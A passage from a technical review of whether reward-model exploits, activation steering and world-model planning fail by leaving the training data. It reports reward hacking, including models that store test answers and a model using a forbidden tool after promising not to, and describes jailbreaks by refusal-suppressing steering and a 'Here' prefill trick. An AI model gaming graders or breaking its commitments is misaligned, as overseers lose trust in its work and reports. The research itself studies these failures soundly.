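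Training on exploits seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preference. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests followed it much more closely than the original did. On one coding habit, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

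These results are hard to describe as a network leaving its data. Both copies of the late checkpoint faced the same task and could give the same responses, but they differed in their beliefs about what would earn a reward. Using a forbidden tool after promising not to is also easy to describe in ordinary language. The trend across checkpoints comes from a single run of o3, and the study used mostly coding tasks, so it doesn't show how common reward-seeking is elsewhere. If the tendency is widespread, though, a model could find faults in its grader by reasoning about them, and would have no particular need for unfamiliar responses.

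### Three kinds of exploit

The cases differ in where the fault lies, and therefore in what would correct it:

| Kind of exploit | Where the fault lies | Example | What should correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar response | The reward model's output where it has little or no data | Gibberish with a high score | Correct judgements of the new responses |
| Wrong judgement of familiar responses | The human judgements, or what the reward model learned from them | Flattery, or missing caveats | Better judgements of the same kinds of response |
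| Incomplete specification | The developers' choice of what to measure | A program that stores the test answers | A fuller or different measure |

Reward-seeking does not need its own row, because it describes how a model looks for exploits. A reward-seeking model could use all three kinds.

Some findings help to tell the kinds apart. If retraining on the optimised model's responses reduces the problem, as Wolf and colleagues found, unfamiliar responses were probably part of the cause. If the judges favour flattery, new comparisons will contain the same preference and retraining will not remove it. If a reward model makes an error on ordinary responses before anyone has optimised against it, the later shift in responses can't be the original cause. The paired answers of Bharadwaj and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues are evidence of such errors.

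Comparing separately trained reward models is less conclusive. If they disagree about a response, their preference data probably didn't determine how to score it. But if they all give a bad response a high score, the judgements in that data may be wrong, or the models may all extrapolate in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging several reward models corrected some errors, but that all of the models overrated certain wordy or formulaic answers.

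Excessive length can belong to either of the first two rows. Suppose longer answers are better throughout the comparisons, and the reward model learns that longer is always better. Reinforcement learning then produces answers far longer than any in the data. If people shown these answers dislike them, the reward model has extrapolated badly, and training it on their judgements will correct it. If people choose the long answers even though they contain nothing more of use, the fault is in the judgements. The text may be the same in both cases, so reading it is not enough to identify the cause.

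An exploit comes from an incomplete specification if it would still work against a perfect copy of the intended measure. The program that stores three answers would still work, since the checker already measures exactly what its author wrote. High-scoring gibberish would fail, because the people whose judgements the reward model imitates would reject it.

The well-known overoptimization curves cannot show how common each kind of error is. In experiments with a gold reward model, that model both provides the labels and defines quality, so biased judgements and incomplete specifications cannot lower the gold score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledges that its set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The fall in the gold score therefore measures only the proxy's failure to reproduce the gold model. Training on real human judgements adds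 the other two kinds of error.

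## Does activation steering fail by leaving the natural activations?

To steer a language model, an operator first collects two contrasting sets of prompts, such as requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. The operator runs the model on both sets and records its activation vector h at one layer, often at the last token of each prompt. The steering vector v is the difference between the two averages:

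v = (average h on the first set) − (average h on the second set)

The operator then runs the model on a new prompt and replaces h with

h + αv

at that layer, often at every token. The number α sets the strength. The later layers compute the next token from the changed vector, and the model's weights stay the same.

According to the common-cause view, adding a large steering vector αv to the activation h moves it outside the range of activations the later layers were trained on, so their output becomes unreliable.

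### From a change of character to nonsense

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) steers a model along the difference between its average activation when it answers as the usual assistant and its average activation when it plays other characters. The researchers told Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, to act as a debugger and asked its name. Without steering, it said it was Qwen, a language model. With some steering away from the assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, an experienced software developer. With more, it said it was a coder called C-17 who prays to the god of the code. At still higher strengths, output quality broke down.

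The breakdown often starts with repetition. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) steered a model towards scientific testing methods, and it produced "How to measure the determination of the method for the determination of the method", and so on.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of steering separately from the damage. Each prompt was paired with two sensible answers, one showing the desired trait and one showing its opposite. The effect is how much more probable the model makes the first answer than the second. The damage is the loss in their combined probability, since an incoherent model gives little probability to either. As the steering strength α increased from zero, the effect first grew in proportion and then levelled off. The combined probability was highest near α = 0 and fell as α moved away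 from zero in either direction. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) also found that as steering gets stronger, the effect levels off while repetition worsens sharply.

Many experiments measure damage by perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts a text well. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) warns that this can mislead, because endlessly repeated text is very predictable.

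Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to activations leaving a manifold. They assume that the later layers work less well as the distance from the manifold grows, derive formulas for the two curves, and find that the formulas fit closely. But they did not measure the distance, and most other explanations also predict that a model works best when undisturbed. They found curves of the same shape when they scaled up changes to the model's weights, so the trade-off is not specific to adding a vector.

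### Straight and curved paths through the week

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied a case where they could map the natural activations. They asked Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each day of the week, they averaged the activations over all questions with that answer. The seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week, and the researchers fitted a smooth closed curve through them.

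They then moved the model from one day to another in 50 steps, replacing its activation at each step. One path was a straight line between the two days' averages, as in ordinary steering, and the other followed the curve. From Monday to Thursday, the curved path moved the model's answer through Tuesday and Wednesday. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the team works, reports in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* that the straight path also led to predictions that weren't days.

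To score a path, they compared the model's output probabilities p at each step with the most similar natural output q, using the distance −ln Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the two are identical. They added up the distances along each path and did the same for three other tasks:

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
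| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

An idealised version shows why the straight path does worse. Put the seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. Halfway along the straight line from Tuesday to Friday, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre, in a region with no natural activations, although it is inside the convex hull of the seven days. Halfway along the arc, the activation is still on the circle, even though it is farther from Tuesday (1.25 against 0.97). The larger change therefore gives the more natural output, which the common-cause view predicts but an explanation based only on the size of the change does not.

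Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from outputs, searching for activations that would make the model's outputs pass through the natural sequence of days, without using the locations of the natural activations. The path they found matched the fitted curve better than a straight line did (an R² of 0.77 against 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match).

This is good evidence that leaving the natural activations distorts the output, but the distortion is mild compared with the collapse of a long text. The experiment measured only the next token, and both paths end at the same point, so steering all the way to Friday produces Friday on either path. The curve also passes through averages of natural activations, so we should expect natural outputs near those averages.

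In a follow-up, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) learned the shape of the paths from the model's outputs instead of fitting a curve through labelled averages. Their paths reached the intended answer on all four tasks. The paths were more natural than those of earlier methods on days and months, by factors of 12 and 2.4, but less natural on letters and ages. Reaching the intended answer therefore didn't depend on taking the most natural path. Oozeer and colleagues claim that a useful low-dimensional approximation exists, but not that a true smooth manifold does.

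### Correcting a steered activation

Refusal or flattery has no obvious loop or line to fit. Luo and colleagues instead trained a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise, on a billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model as it read web pages. They use it to correct a steered activation h′ = h + αv. After rescaling h′ so that each coordinate has a typical size of 1, they mix it with random noise ε:

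z = (1 − t)h′ + tε, with t = 0.5

The diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps. Because it was trained only on natural activations, it fills in the lost detail with values typical of them. The information that the noise didn't erase remains, ideally including the intended trait. A larger t corrects more but also erases more of the steering.

They tested this on positive sentiment, on character traits such as "evil", and on 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, each meant to stand for one concept. In all three tests, a language model rated the corrected text more fluent at the same strength of the trait. On sentiment, the correction helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation, and it improved as the researchers used more computing power to train the diffusion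 model.

So some of the damage isn't needed to produce the effect, but the trade-off remains. In one comparison of "evil" steering, the fluency score was only 34 out of 100 both at α = 2 without the correction and at α = 3 with it. The failures only shrink here, whereas the third test set out earlier requires them to vanish or nearly vanish when the input stays near the data.

The diffusion model may be too inaccurate for a fair test. Luo and colleagues compared its samples with real activations using the Fréchet distance, which measures how much two sets differ in their averages and spreads. For the larger Llama model, the distance was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real activations. A corrected activation may therefore still be somewhat unnatural.

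Luo and colleagues also replaced real activations with reconstructions and measured how much worse the language model became at predicting text. Sparse-autoencoder reconstructions raised its loss by 0.198. Mixing real activations half and half with noise and then restoring them with the diffusion model raised it by only 0.051. They suspect that the autoencoder's reconstructions lie farther off the manifold. The loss alone can't confirm this, because a reconstruction that stays on the manifold can also raise the loss if it is missing information.

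### States that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) ask in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* whether any prompt could produce a steered activation. A function is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space. The function from prompts to activations cannot be surjective, because finite texts produce only isolated points, as described earlier, which one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

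That leaves open whether a steered activation might happen to land on one of those points. To rule this out, they consider the squared distance between a steered activation and the natural activation of some other prompt, as a function of the model's parameters Θ:

g(Θ) = ‖h_other(Θ) − (h(Θ) + v(Θ))‖²

For common language model designs, g is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. Mishra and colleagues construct parameters for which g is not zero, so the two activations coincide with probability zero when parameters are randomly initialised. This remains true after any finite number of training steps. The probabilities also sum to zero over all pairs of prompts, so almost surely no pair coincides. The proof covers steering vectors computed from differences of averages. If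 someone designs a vector to match another prompt's activation exactly, the two activations almost surely separate again at the next token.

The theorem concerns whether activations are exactly equal, not how close they are. As with the strict definition of a manifold discussed earlier, even a change too small to have any effect takes an activation off the set. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to future work. Their theorem also doesn't cover the rounding that computers apply to every number, though they found similar results in a model with heavily rounded weights.

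Their experiments are more informative about distance. They used three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and ten prompts for each of two steering vectors, one that suppresses refusal and one that adds an "evil" character. An existing algorithm recovers a prompt from its activations one token at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeping the one that matches. It recovered every prompt from natural activations but found no match for steered ones, even at the first token. When the researchers accepted the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, even at high α, and the model gave that prompt its usual, unsteered answer. Steering had moved the activation away from the original without bringing it closer to that of any other prompt, at least among prompts of the same length.

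Steering can make a model comply with a harmful request, and people often take this as a sign that the right prompt could do so too. Mishra and colleagues conclude that this inference is invalid. They compared steering with a simple trick that forces the model's answer to begin with the word "Here". The table gives the share of 572 harmful requests with which three of their seven models complied:

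| Model | No attack | "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16% | 96% | 98% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4% | 93% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to withstand attacks on its activations | 0% | 0% | 91% |

Steering broke all three models, including the one that fully resisted the "Here" trick, so its success is weak evidence of which models a text-based attack can break.

But the theorem doesn't rule out a prompt producing the same behaviour. Different activations can lead to the same words, and the "Here" trick made two of these models comply almost as often as steering did. In another experiment, the researchers placed up to 64 examples of compliance before the harmful request. As they added examples, the model complied more often while its activations moved farther from the steered ones. A steering test can therefore show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but developers also have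 to test prompts to find out whether users can elicit it.

### Length, interference and repair

Adding a vector also changes the length of the activation. If αv is as long as h and at right angles to it, their sum is 41% longer than h. This length is realistic for αv, since Luo and colleagues often needed steering vectors at least about as long as the activation. *A Coin Flip Per Token* restores the original length after steering and also discourages the model from repeating tokens. Together, these changes made the text more fluent without weakening the steering effect, but the result doesn't show how much restoring the length contributed.

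Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, blame interference between overlapping features, much like the superposition account of adversarial examples. If x is the steered activation, the expected disturbance to other features is

D = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is a matrix that gives most weight to the directions in which natural activations are largest, because the model uses these most. Across six benchmarks, D had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy. This is weak evidence by itself, since stronger steering raises D and lowers accuracy whatever the cause.

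However, D and the Mahalanobis distance described earlier rank directions differently by how dangerous they are. Suppose natural activations are centred on zero, with a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A step of length 1 along the first direction adds 100 to D but only 0.01 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. A step of the same length along the second adds 1 to both. The second step should therefore do more damage if the damage comes from leaving the data, while the first should do more if it comes from disturbing features in use.

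Nguyen and colleagues built a method that minimises D while keeping the activation's length fixed. It steered more successfully than rotating the activation directly towards the target, which also keeps the length fixed, and it preserved the model's performance. The method favours changes in directions that natural activations use little, so its success counts against the common-cause view, at least when steering is weak enough for the text to stay coherent.

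Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, also found that a steering vector's direction matters more than its size. On many inputs, ordinary steering pushes behaviour the wrong way. They looked for directions of high curvature, in which a small change to the steering vector rapidly changes its effect. Steering along these directions reversed the intended behaviour in 53 to 100% of cases, depending on the condition. Removing them from the vector shortened it by less than 3% in typical settings but cut its curvature by a median factor of 4. Direction also mattered more than size for adversarial images. Curvature doesn't show whether the high-curvature directions also lead away from the natural activations.

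Steering at moderate strength is a problem for a simple version of the common-cause view. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, the steered activations were far from those of every token they tried, yet the models wrote fluent answers. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, suggest that later layers repair the disturbance. They made artificial activations with the same average, variances and correlations as natural ones, then measured how much the next layer changed their length. Natural activations usually grew a little, while artificial ones often shrank. In the layers where this difference was clearest, it alone separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, depending on the model. After several layers, the artificial activations began to grow like natural ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret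 as the model moving them back towards its natural states.

They describe these states as lying in basins, regions where small changes have relatively little effect on later layers, separated by more sensitive zones. On this account, steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. When a user asked Llama 3 8B why the sky is blue, moving the activation at the first token of the reply into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse.

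If so, a steering vector can fail by stopping short of the basin or overshooting it. To test this, Finlayson and colleagues steered from English to Chinese and chose α separately for each token so that the activation landed at the bottom of the next basin. On text from a different source than the one used to tune the fixed α, the share of Chinese tokens rose from 74.8% to 77.9%, and the share in other scripts fell from 8.2% to 6.6%. The gain is small, and the test covered only single tokens.

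If later layers can correct only limited displacements, repair is compatible with the common-cause view and would also explain why weak steering does little damage. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) offers some support. It describes a language model whose layers keep only the strongest features of each activation, which can remove parts that steering has added. This model lost fluency more slowly than an ordinary one as steering grew stronger.

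### Limiting the displacement

If leaving the natural activations causes the damage, an operator could choose α so that each activation stays among them. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, record activations on prompts that already produce the desired behaviour and reduce them to fewer dimensions. For each token, they choose the largest α for which

d(h + αv) ≤ d₀.₉₅

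where d is the Mahalanobis distance from the recorded activations, and 95% of those activations lie within d₀.₉₅. If no α satisfies the condition, they take the one that comes closest. An activation that already shows the behaviour thus gets a small push and a distant one gets a larger push.

Across six models and seven datasets, the method had an average rank of 1.67 among four, where 1 is best, compared with 2.52 for the better of two fixed strengths. But the limit is rather loose. Most of Finlayson and colleagues' artificial activations would probably fall within it, because they matched natural ones in the statistics that the Mahalanobis distance uses, even though the model's layers process them differently.

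In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama 3.3 70B to hide its mistakes and steered it back towards honesty. Their method leaves most tokens unsteered. It changes an activation only if its position along the honesty direction is below a threshold, and then moves it into the range typical of honest answers. Single replies were about as coherent with this method as with the same vector added to every token. Over several turns, steering every token equally made the model repeat itself a great deal, while selective steering caused much less repetition.

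*The Assistant Axis* uses a method called activation capping, which sets a floor τ for the position of h along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along v. If τ is 3 and the position is 1, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 3. If the position is 5, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions across 912,000 recorded responses, which included both ordinary answers and role-play. They capped activations in eight layers of Qwen 3 32B and sixteen of Llama 3.3 70B. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that ask the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests, and it did not lower performance on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

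Capping keeps activations within a usual range, but the states it corrects are also natural, because ordinary text produces them. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when the topic was coding, but drifted away from it when the topic was users' emotional problems or AI consciousness, without any steering or deliberate attack. In one such conversation, Qwen came to endorse a user's delusions in fluent prose. The floor is set so that a quarter of the recorded responses lie below it. Capping therefore restricts activations to a desirable part of the natural range, and its success is not evidence that bad behaviour comes from leaving the natural range.

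The usual range also depends on the data used to measure it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that floors measured on English text do not transfer to other languages. If a language's normal activations lie below the English floor, capping would change them even when the model is behaving well.

### What an intervention reveals about a model

Interpretability researchers change activations to find out what they do. An intervention can have a real effect without showing how the model normally works, because later layers may respond to the altered state in a way that they never respond to a natural one. For example, if removing a direction stops a model from refusing, that result alone doesn't establish that the model normally uses this direction to decide whether to refuse.

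In the weekday task, steering along the curved path shows that the model represents the order of the week. A researcher who tried only the straight path might conclude otherwise, because probability would jump between distant days. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore suggest describing a model's internal variables by positions along fitted manifolds, such as the position around the weekly loop, rather than by straight directions. So far they have tested this on simple concepts with a known order, leaving harder ones such as refusal and flattery to future work.

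A steering vector that successfully changes a behaviour may not be the model's own representation of that behaviour. *Activation Flow* (2026) reviews findings that such a vector can still be poor at detecting when the behaviour occurs, and that different vectors at the same layer can have roughly the same effect.

Researchers can reduce the problem by using only activations recorded on real prompts. But an activation copied from one prompt into another may still not fit with the activations of the surrounding tokens, which later layers also use. Luo and colleagues' diffusion model would not detect this mismatch, because it models each token's activation separately.

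## Do planners fail because they enter regions without data?

Suppose a robot has to push a block onto a target. A planner proposes several plans, each a sequence of actions. For each plan, a world model predicts the state after the first action, then uses that prediction to predict the next state, and so on to the end of the plan. Researchers call this chain of predictions a rollout. The planner picks the plan whose last predicted state is closest to the goal. The robot usually executes only the first few actions before planning again from the state it actually reached.

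Planners search for actions in two main ways. The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws many random action sequences from a normal distribution, keeps the best-scoring ones, centres the distribution on them and repeats. Gradient-based planning starts from one sequence and repeatedly changes its actions in the direction that lowers the predicted distance to the goal, much as an attacker changes an image's pixels. Neither method checks whether the training data contain anything like the actions it proposes.

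### How errors grow and how a search selects them

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, describe how errors compound over a rollout. If the state is a single number and the world model is linear, the error after each step is

eₖ₊₁ = a · eₖ + εₖ

Here eₖ is the error so far, εₖ is the new error at this step, and a is the factor by which the model multiplies the current state to predict the next one. If every step adds the same small error ε, the total after 50 steps is about 10ε for a = 0.9, 50ε for a = 1 and 1,160ε for a = 1.1. A one-step accuracy that is ample for one system can therefore be useless for another. You et al. also assume that the new error grows with distance from the data manifold, so a rollout that drifts off the manifold makes larger errors, which can carry it farther away.

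Compounding errors make predictions wrong in either direction, but the search favours errors that make a plan look good. You et al. prove that if the predicted and true costs of every plan differ by at most g, the chosen plan's true cost is at most 2g above the best plan's. The chosen plan's true cost is at most its predicted cost plus g. Its predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's predicted cost, which is at most the best plan's true cost plus g.

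A planner can lose as much as 2g. If a bad plan with a true cost of 10 and a good plan with a true cost of 4 both have a predicted cost of 7, then g is 3, and a planner that picks the bad plan loses 6. You et al. call a bad plan with a low predicted cost a hole. Overestimating a bad plan's cost does no harm.

A low average error on recorded data does not limit g, because a model can predict every recorded step exactly and still be wrong everywhere else. In You and colleagues' experiments, success rates differed by 14 percentage points between models trained with different random seeds. One-step error on held-out data hardly correlated with success, but accuracy on states the planner could reach did.

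The theorem doesn't establish where the errors are, though, and a planner can also exploit a mistake about a familiar situation. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the robot's internal state no longer tracks the obstacle, the world model may predict a clear path and the planner may choose it, even if the training data contain many such obstacles.

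### Actions that no expert took

Expert demonstrations show only the actions that the experts chose, but a planner has to compare these with other actions. In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) trained small world models on 164 demonstrations of Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target. Others were also trained on "branches", which Pandya made by adding random noise to recorded actions and simulating the results. Both kinds of model received the same number of training updates and included a policy, a network that picks actions directly by imitating the experts.

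| Average over 15 training runs | Demonstrations only | With branches |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the block's position after 10 random actions | 14.8 pixels | 7.1 pixels |
| Rank correlation between predicted and true costs of plans | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Share of the target covered, using the policy alone | 72.1% | 71.4% |
| Share of the target covered, using the planner | 43.8% | 78.4% |

On recorded expert actions, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate. But with demonstrations only, planning did much worse than the policy alone, and adding data on other actions made planning better than the policy. We would expect this if a lack of data caused much of the failure.

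The branches solved only part of the problem. Plans chosen with the better model made 1.2 pixels of progress on average, compared with a predicted 10.9. Scoring the plans with the simulator instead of the learned model raised coverage by another 12.2 points. Some failures did not come from the world model. Even with the exact simulator, coverage was only 49.4% when each search started from the previous plan instead of the policy's proposal.

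In *Skill-JEPA*, Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and moved the planner's proposals closer to the data. CEM normally starts with random commands, which make a four-legged robot twitch rather than walk. The researchers trained a network to turn a short list of random numbers, which they call a skill, into four steps of action typical of the data in the robot's current state. The planner then searched over skills, using the same algorithm and data as before.

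Average success rose from 87% to 92% for goals 20 steps away and from 42% to 62% for goals 80 steps away. In a maze where a four-legged robot had to reach a goal two cells away, it rose from 0.4% to 38%. In the model they examined most closely, predictions were no more accurate on recorded data but usually more accurate on the planner's initial proposals. The gain disappeared without the part of training that matches skills to the planner's starting distribution.

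This comes close to the third test described earlier, in which a search must stay near the data but is otherwise just as thorough. Failures became less common but still occurred. The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of staying near the data, because random twitches are bad plans even in a perfect model. Couso Coddou and colleagues acknowledge that skills may help partly by focusing the search on useful behaviour. On Push-T, success improved even though long predictions did not become more accurate.

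More searching sometimes made results worse. In a task of moving between two rooms, keeping the best of a single batch of random skills succeeded 94% of the time at 80 steps, while repeated refinement with CEM succeeded 69% of the time. The proof that the model stays accurate covers only the first batch, because refinement can move the search towards skills that are rare in the data.

### Retraining on the planner's own plans

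If missing data cause the failures, developers should be able to fix them by carrying out the planner's plans, recording what happens and training on the results. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, tried this in a simulator. They also tried adversarial training, with small changes to recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the world model's error. The table shows how often gradient-based planning succeeded:

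| Task | Original model | Retrained on its own plans | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% |

Parthasarathy and colleagues presented both methods as improvements in an earlier version of the paper, but they call retraining ineffective in the revised version. Retraining did not reduce the gap between the model's predictions and the simulator, so they doubt that poor data coverage is the underlying cause. They think the shape of the predicted cost matters more, since it had many local minima that could trap a gradient search. Adversarial training smoothed out these minima and also reduced the gap.

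The altered examples contain no new facts about the world, because nobody runs the altered action in the simulator. The model learns to predict the original next state. A model can therefore become more reliable outside the region its data covers without any real data from there.

However, the result doesn't rule out unfamiliar states as a cause. A planner that searches a retrained model may find new errors in states the new data don't cover. Pandya's branches may have worked better because they covered a wide area around the demonstrations. It may also have helped that the planner compared 256 sampled plans instead of following gradients, since a planner that follows gradients is good at finding narrow errors.

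### Support and model error together

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, compared successful and failed plans on Push-T under four conditions, from the training demonstrations to random movements in scenes with altered colours, shapes and sizes. Prediction error was higher in the less familiar conditions, but the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. Maes and colleagues take this to suggest that the main cause of failure is unfamiliar inputs rather than the size of the prediction error.

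That claim goes further than the evidence. Unfamiliar inputs presumably cause failures by making predictions wrong. But an average error over a whole trajectory can miss the errors that matter, which are those that change how the planner ranks its options. If the model overrates every plan by the same amount, the planner still picks the best one.

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, allow for this in a bound on regret, the difference in value between the best action and the chosen one. For a planner that always takes the action with the highest predicted value, the bound is

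regret ≤ ε · ‖α* − α‖

Here ε is the typical error in predicted value on the training data, after subtracting any error shared by all actions. The weight α is the probability that the planner takes an action divided by that action's probability in the data, and α* is the same ratio for the best possible planner. The bars denote a root mean square over the data.

For example, suppose the data mostly contain a default action, with the rest split equally among ten alternatives, and the planner picks an alternative when the default is best. If the alternatives make up 25% of the data, ‖α* − α‖ is about 6.4. If they make up 0.5%, it is about 45, so the same model error allows seven times as much regret. If the chosen action never occurs in the data, the bound is infinite. Model error and lack of support multiply in the bound, so a more accurate model needs less support.

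Kim and colleagues tested this with world models that predict videos, varying how often the training data departed from a default action. They measured regret, which is 0 for the best available action and averages 1 for a random one. Average regret across four sets of tasks was 0.13 when 25% of the training videos showed actions other than the default, 0.26 when 5% did, and 0.69 when 0.5% did. This is strong evidence that missing data matter, because the researchers controlled the data.

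They turned the bound into a certificate that compares the predicted advantage of a decision with an allowance for model error and lack of support. In a simulated tabletop task, the 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Selecting the 22% with the best video quality on a standard measure instead gave a regret of 0.49, worse than the 0.26 of the others.

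When alternatives were very rare in the data, comparing 128 actions instead of 16 left regret at about 0.75. When 5% of the data showed alternatives, the same increase reduced regret from 0.45 to 0.30. New data helped most when it showed the missing actions: 300 such videos reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while 300 more from the original source reduced it only to 0.38. Retraining failed in Parthasarathy and colleagues' experiments, but the planning problem here was simpler. Each plan was a single choice from a set of actions, so 300 videos could cover much of what the planner might choose.

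### A penalty for uncertainty

Offline reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Its value estimates depend on actions that are missing from the record, and training spreads any overestimate to earlier steps. Some methods keep the agent close to the recorded actions. Others train a world model on the record so that the agent can try new actions inside the model, but the agent may then exploit the model's mistakes.

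*MOPO* (2020) dealt with this by replacing the reward r with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u estimates the world model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one action has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 3, and another has 7 and 0.5. With λ = 2, their penalised rewards are 4 and 6, so the agent prefers the safer one. *MOPO* proves that, under certain assumptions, the resulting agent does about as well as any policy that stays where uncertainty is low. If the world model is perfect and u is zero everywhere, the theory promises the best possible policy. Researchers still use this kind of penalty, for example in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which applies it to real robots.

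The penalty also discourages the agent from taking unfamiliar actions that are good. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. The data cover only one of them, which pays out half the time. With a large enough λ, the agent always plays that machine, even if the other one pays out more often. An agent trained without the penalty briefly tries the unknown machine and then settles on the better one.

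### Exact dynamics, exploding values

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the claim that a perfect model produces the best policy. They replaced the learned world model in a leading penalised method with the simulator's true dynamics and changed nothing else. With no model error, the penalties in this and similar methods are all zero, so the methods become the same procedure.

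The table shows scores for three simulated robots, where about 100 is expert performance. The last column is for their own method, described below.

| Robot (expert and mediocre data) | Penalised method, learned model | Penalised method, true dynamics | Sims and colleagues' method, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

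Over nine datasets, the penalised method's score fell by more than 80% on five and hardly changed on two, both for Halfcheetah.

The cause is the length of the rollouts. To limit compounding error, these methods start from recorded states and simulate only a few steps, often one or five. As a result, some states appear only at the end of a rollout. Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at the last step but no policy can reach it earlier.

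For example, imagine a corridor with positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. The agent can only move right, no move earns a reward, and a move from position 3 ends the episode, so the true value of every position is 0. The recorded states are positions 0 and 1, and each rollout has two steps:

- 0 → 1 → 2
- 1 → 2 → 3

The rollout from 0 ends at position 2, but the rollout from 1 continues from there, so training updates the value of position 2. No rollout continues from position 3, which makes it edge-of-reach. Training uses the value of position 3 in the target for position 2 but never corrects that value.

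Suppose the dynamics are exact and the value function is w · x for position x, with w = 1 at the start and γ = 0.99. Each round of training fits w to the reward plus γ times the value of the next position, which multiplies w by 1.65. After 20 rounds, the value of position 3 has risen from 3 to about 67,000. The values of positions 2 and 3 both depend on w, so raising the value of position 2 also raises the value of position 3, which in turn raises the next target for position 2. If the training data also includes a single step from position 3, with its correct target of 0, the factor falls from 1.65 to 0.66 and all values shrink towards 0.

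An agent that can choose between actions makes the problem worse, because it also moves towards states whose values are overestimated. In a two-dimensional test world with exact dynamics, Sims and colleagues trained an agent using 10-step rollouts for a 30-step task. The agent improved at first, then began to ignore the reward and head for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Correcting the values only at edge-of-reach states, about 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem.

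With learned models, values exploded to more than 10 billion. Model errors could explain this only if the world models predicted rewards of about 100 million per step, but the predicted rewards were below 10 and close to the true ones.

Their own method trains several value functions and uses their lowest estimate in each target. It worked with both learned and true dynamics. They also found that *MOPO*'s penalty correlates with the disagreement among value functions, at 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets. Penalties on model uncertainty may therefore have worked partly because they happened to keep agents away from edge-of-reach states.

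The learned models in this benchmark are very accurate over short rollouts, so the result doesn't show that model errors are harmless elsewhere. On a harder benchmark with images, Sims and colleagues kept a penalty on model uncertainty because it improved performance.

### Whose data?

An edge-of-reach state can be a perfectly ordinary position for a robot. With exact dynamics, the simulator predicts it correctly, yet the value function has never trained on it. A planning system can contain several learned components with different training data, and an input that is familiar to one may be unfamiliar to another:

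| Component | What it trains on | Example of an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
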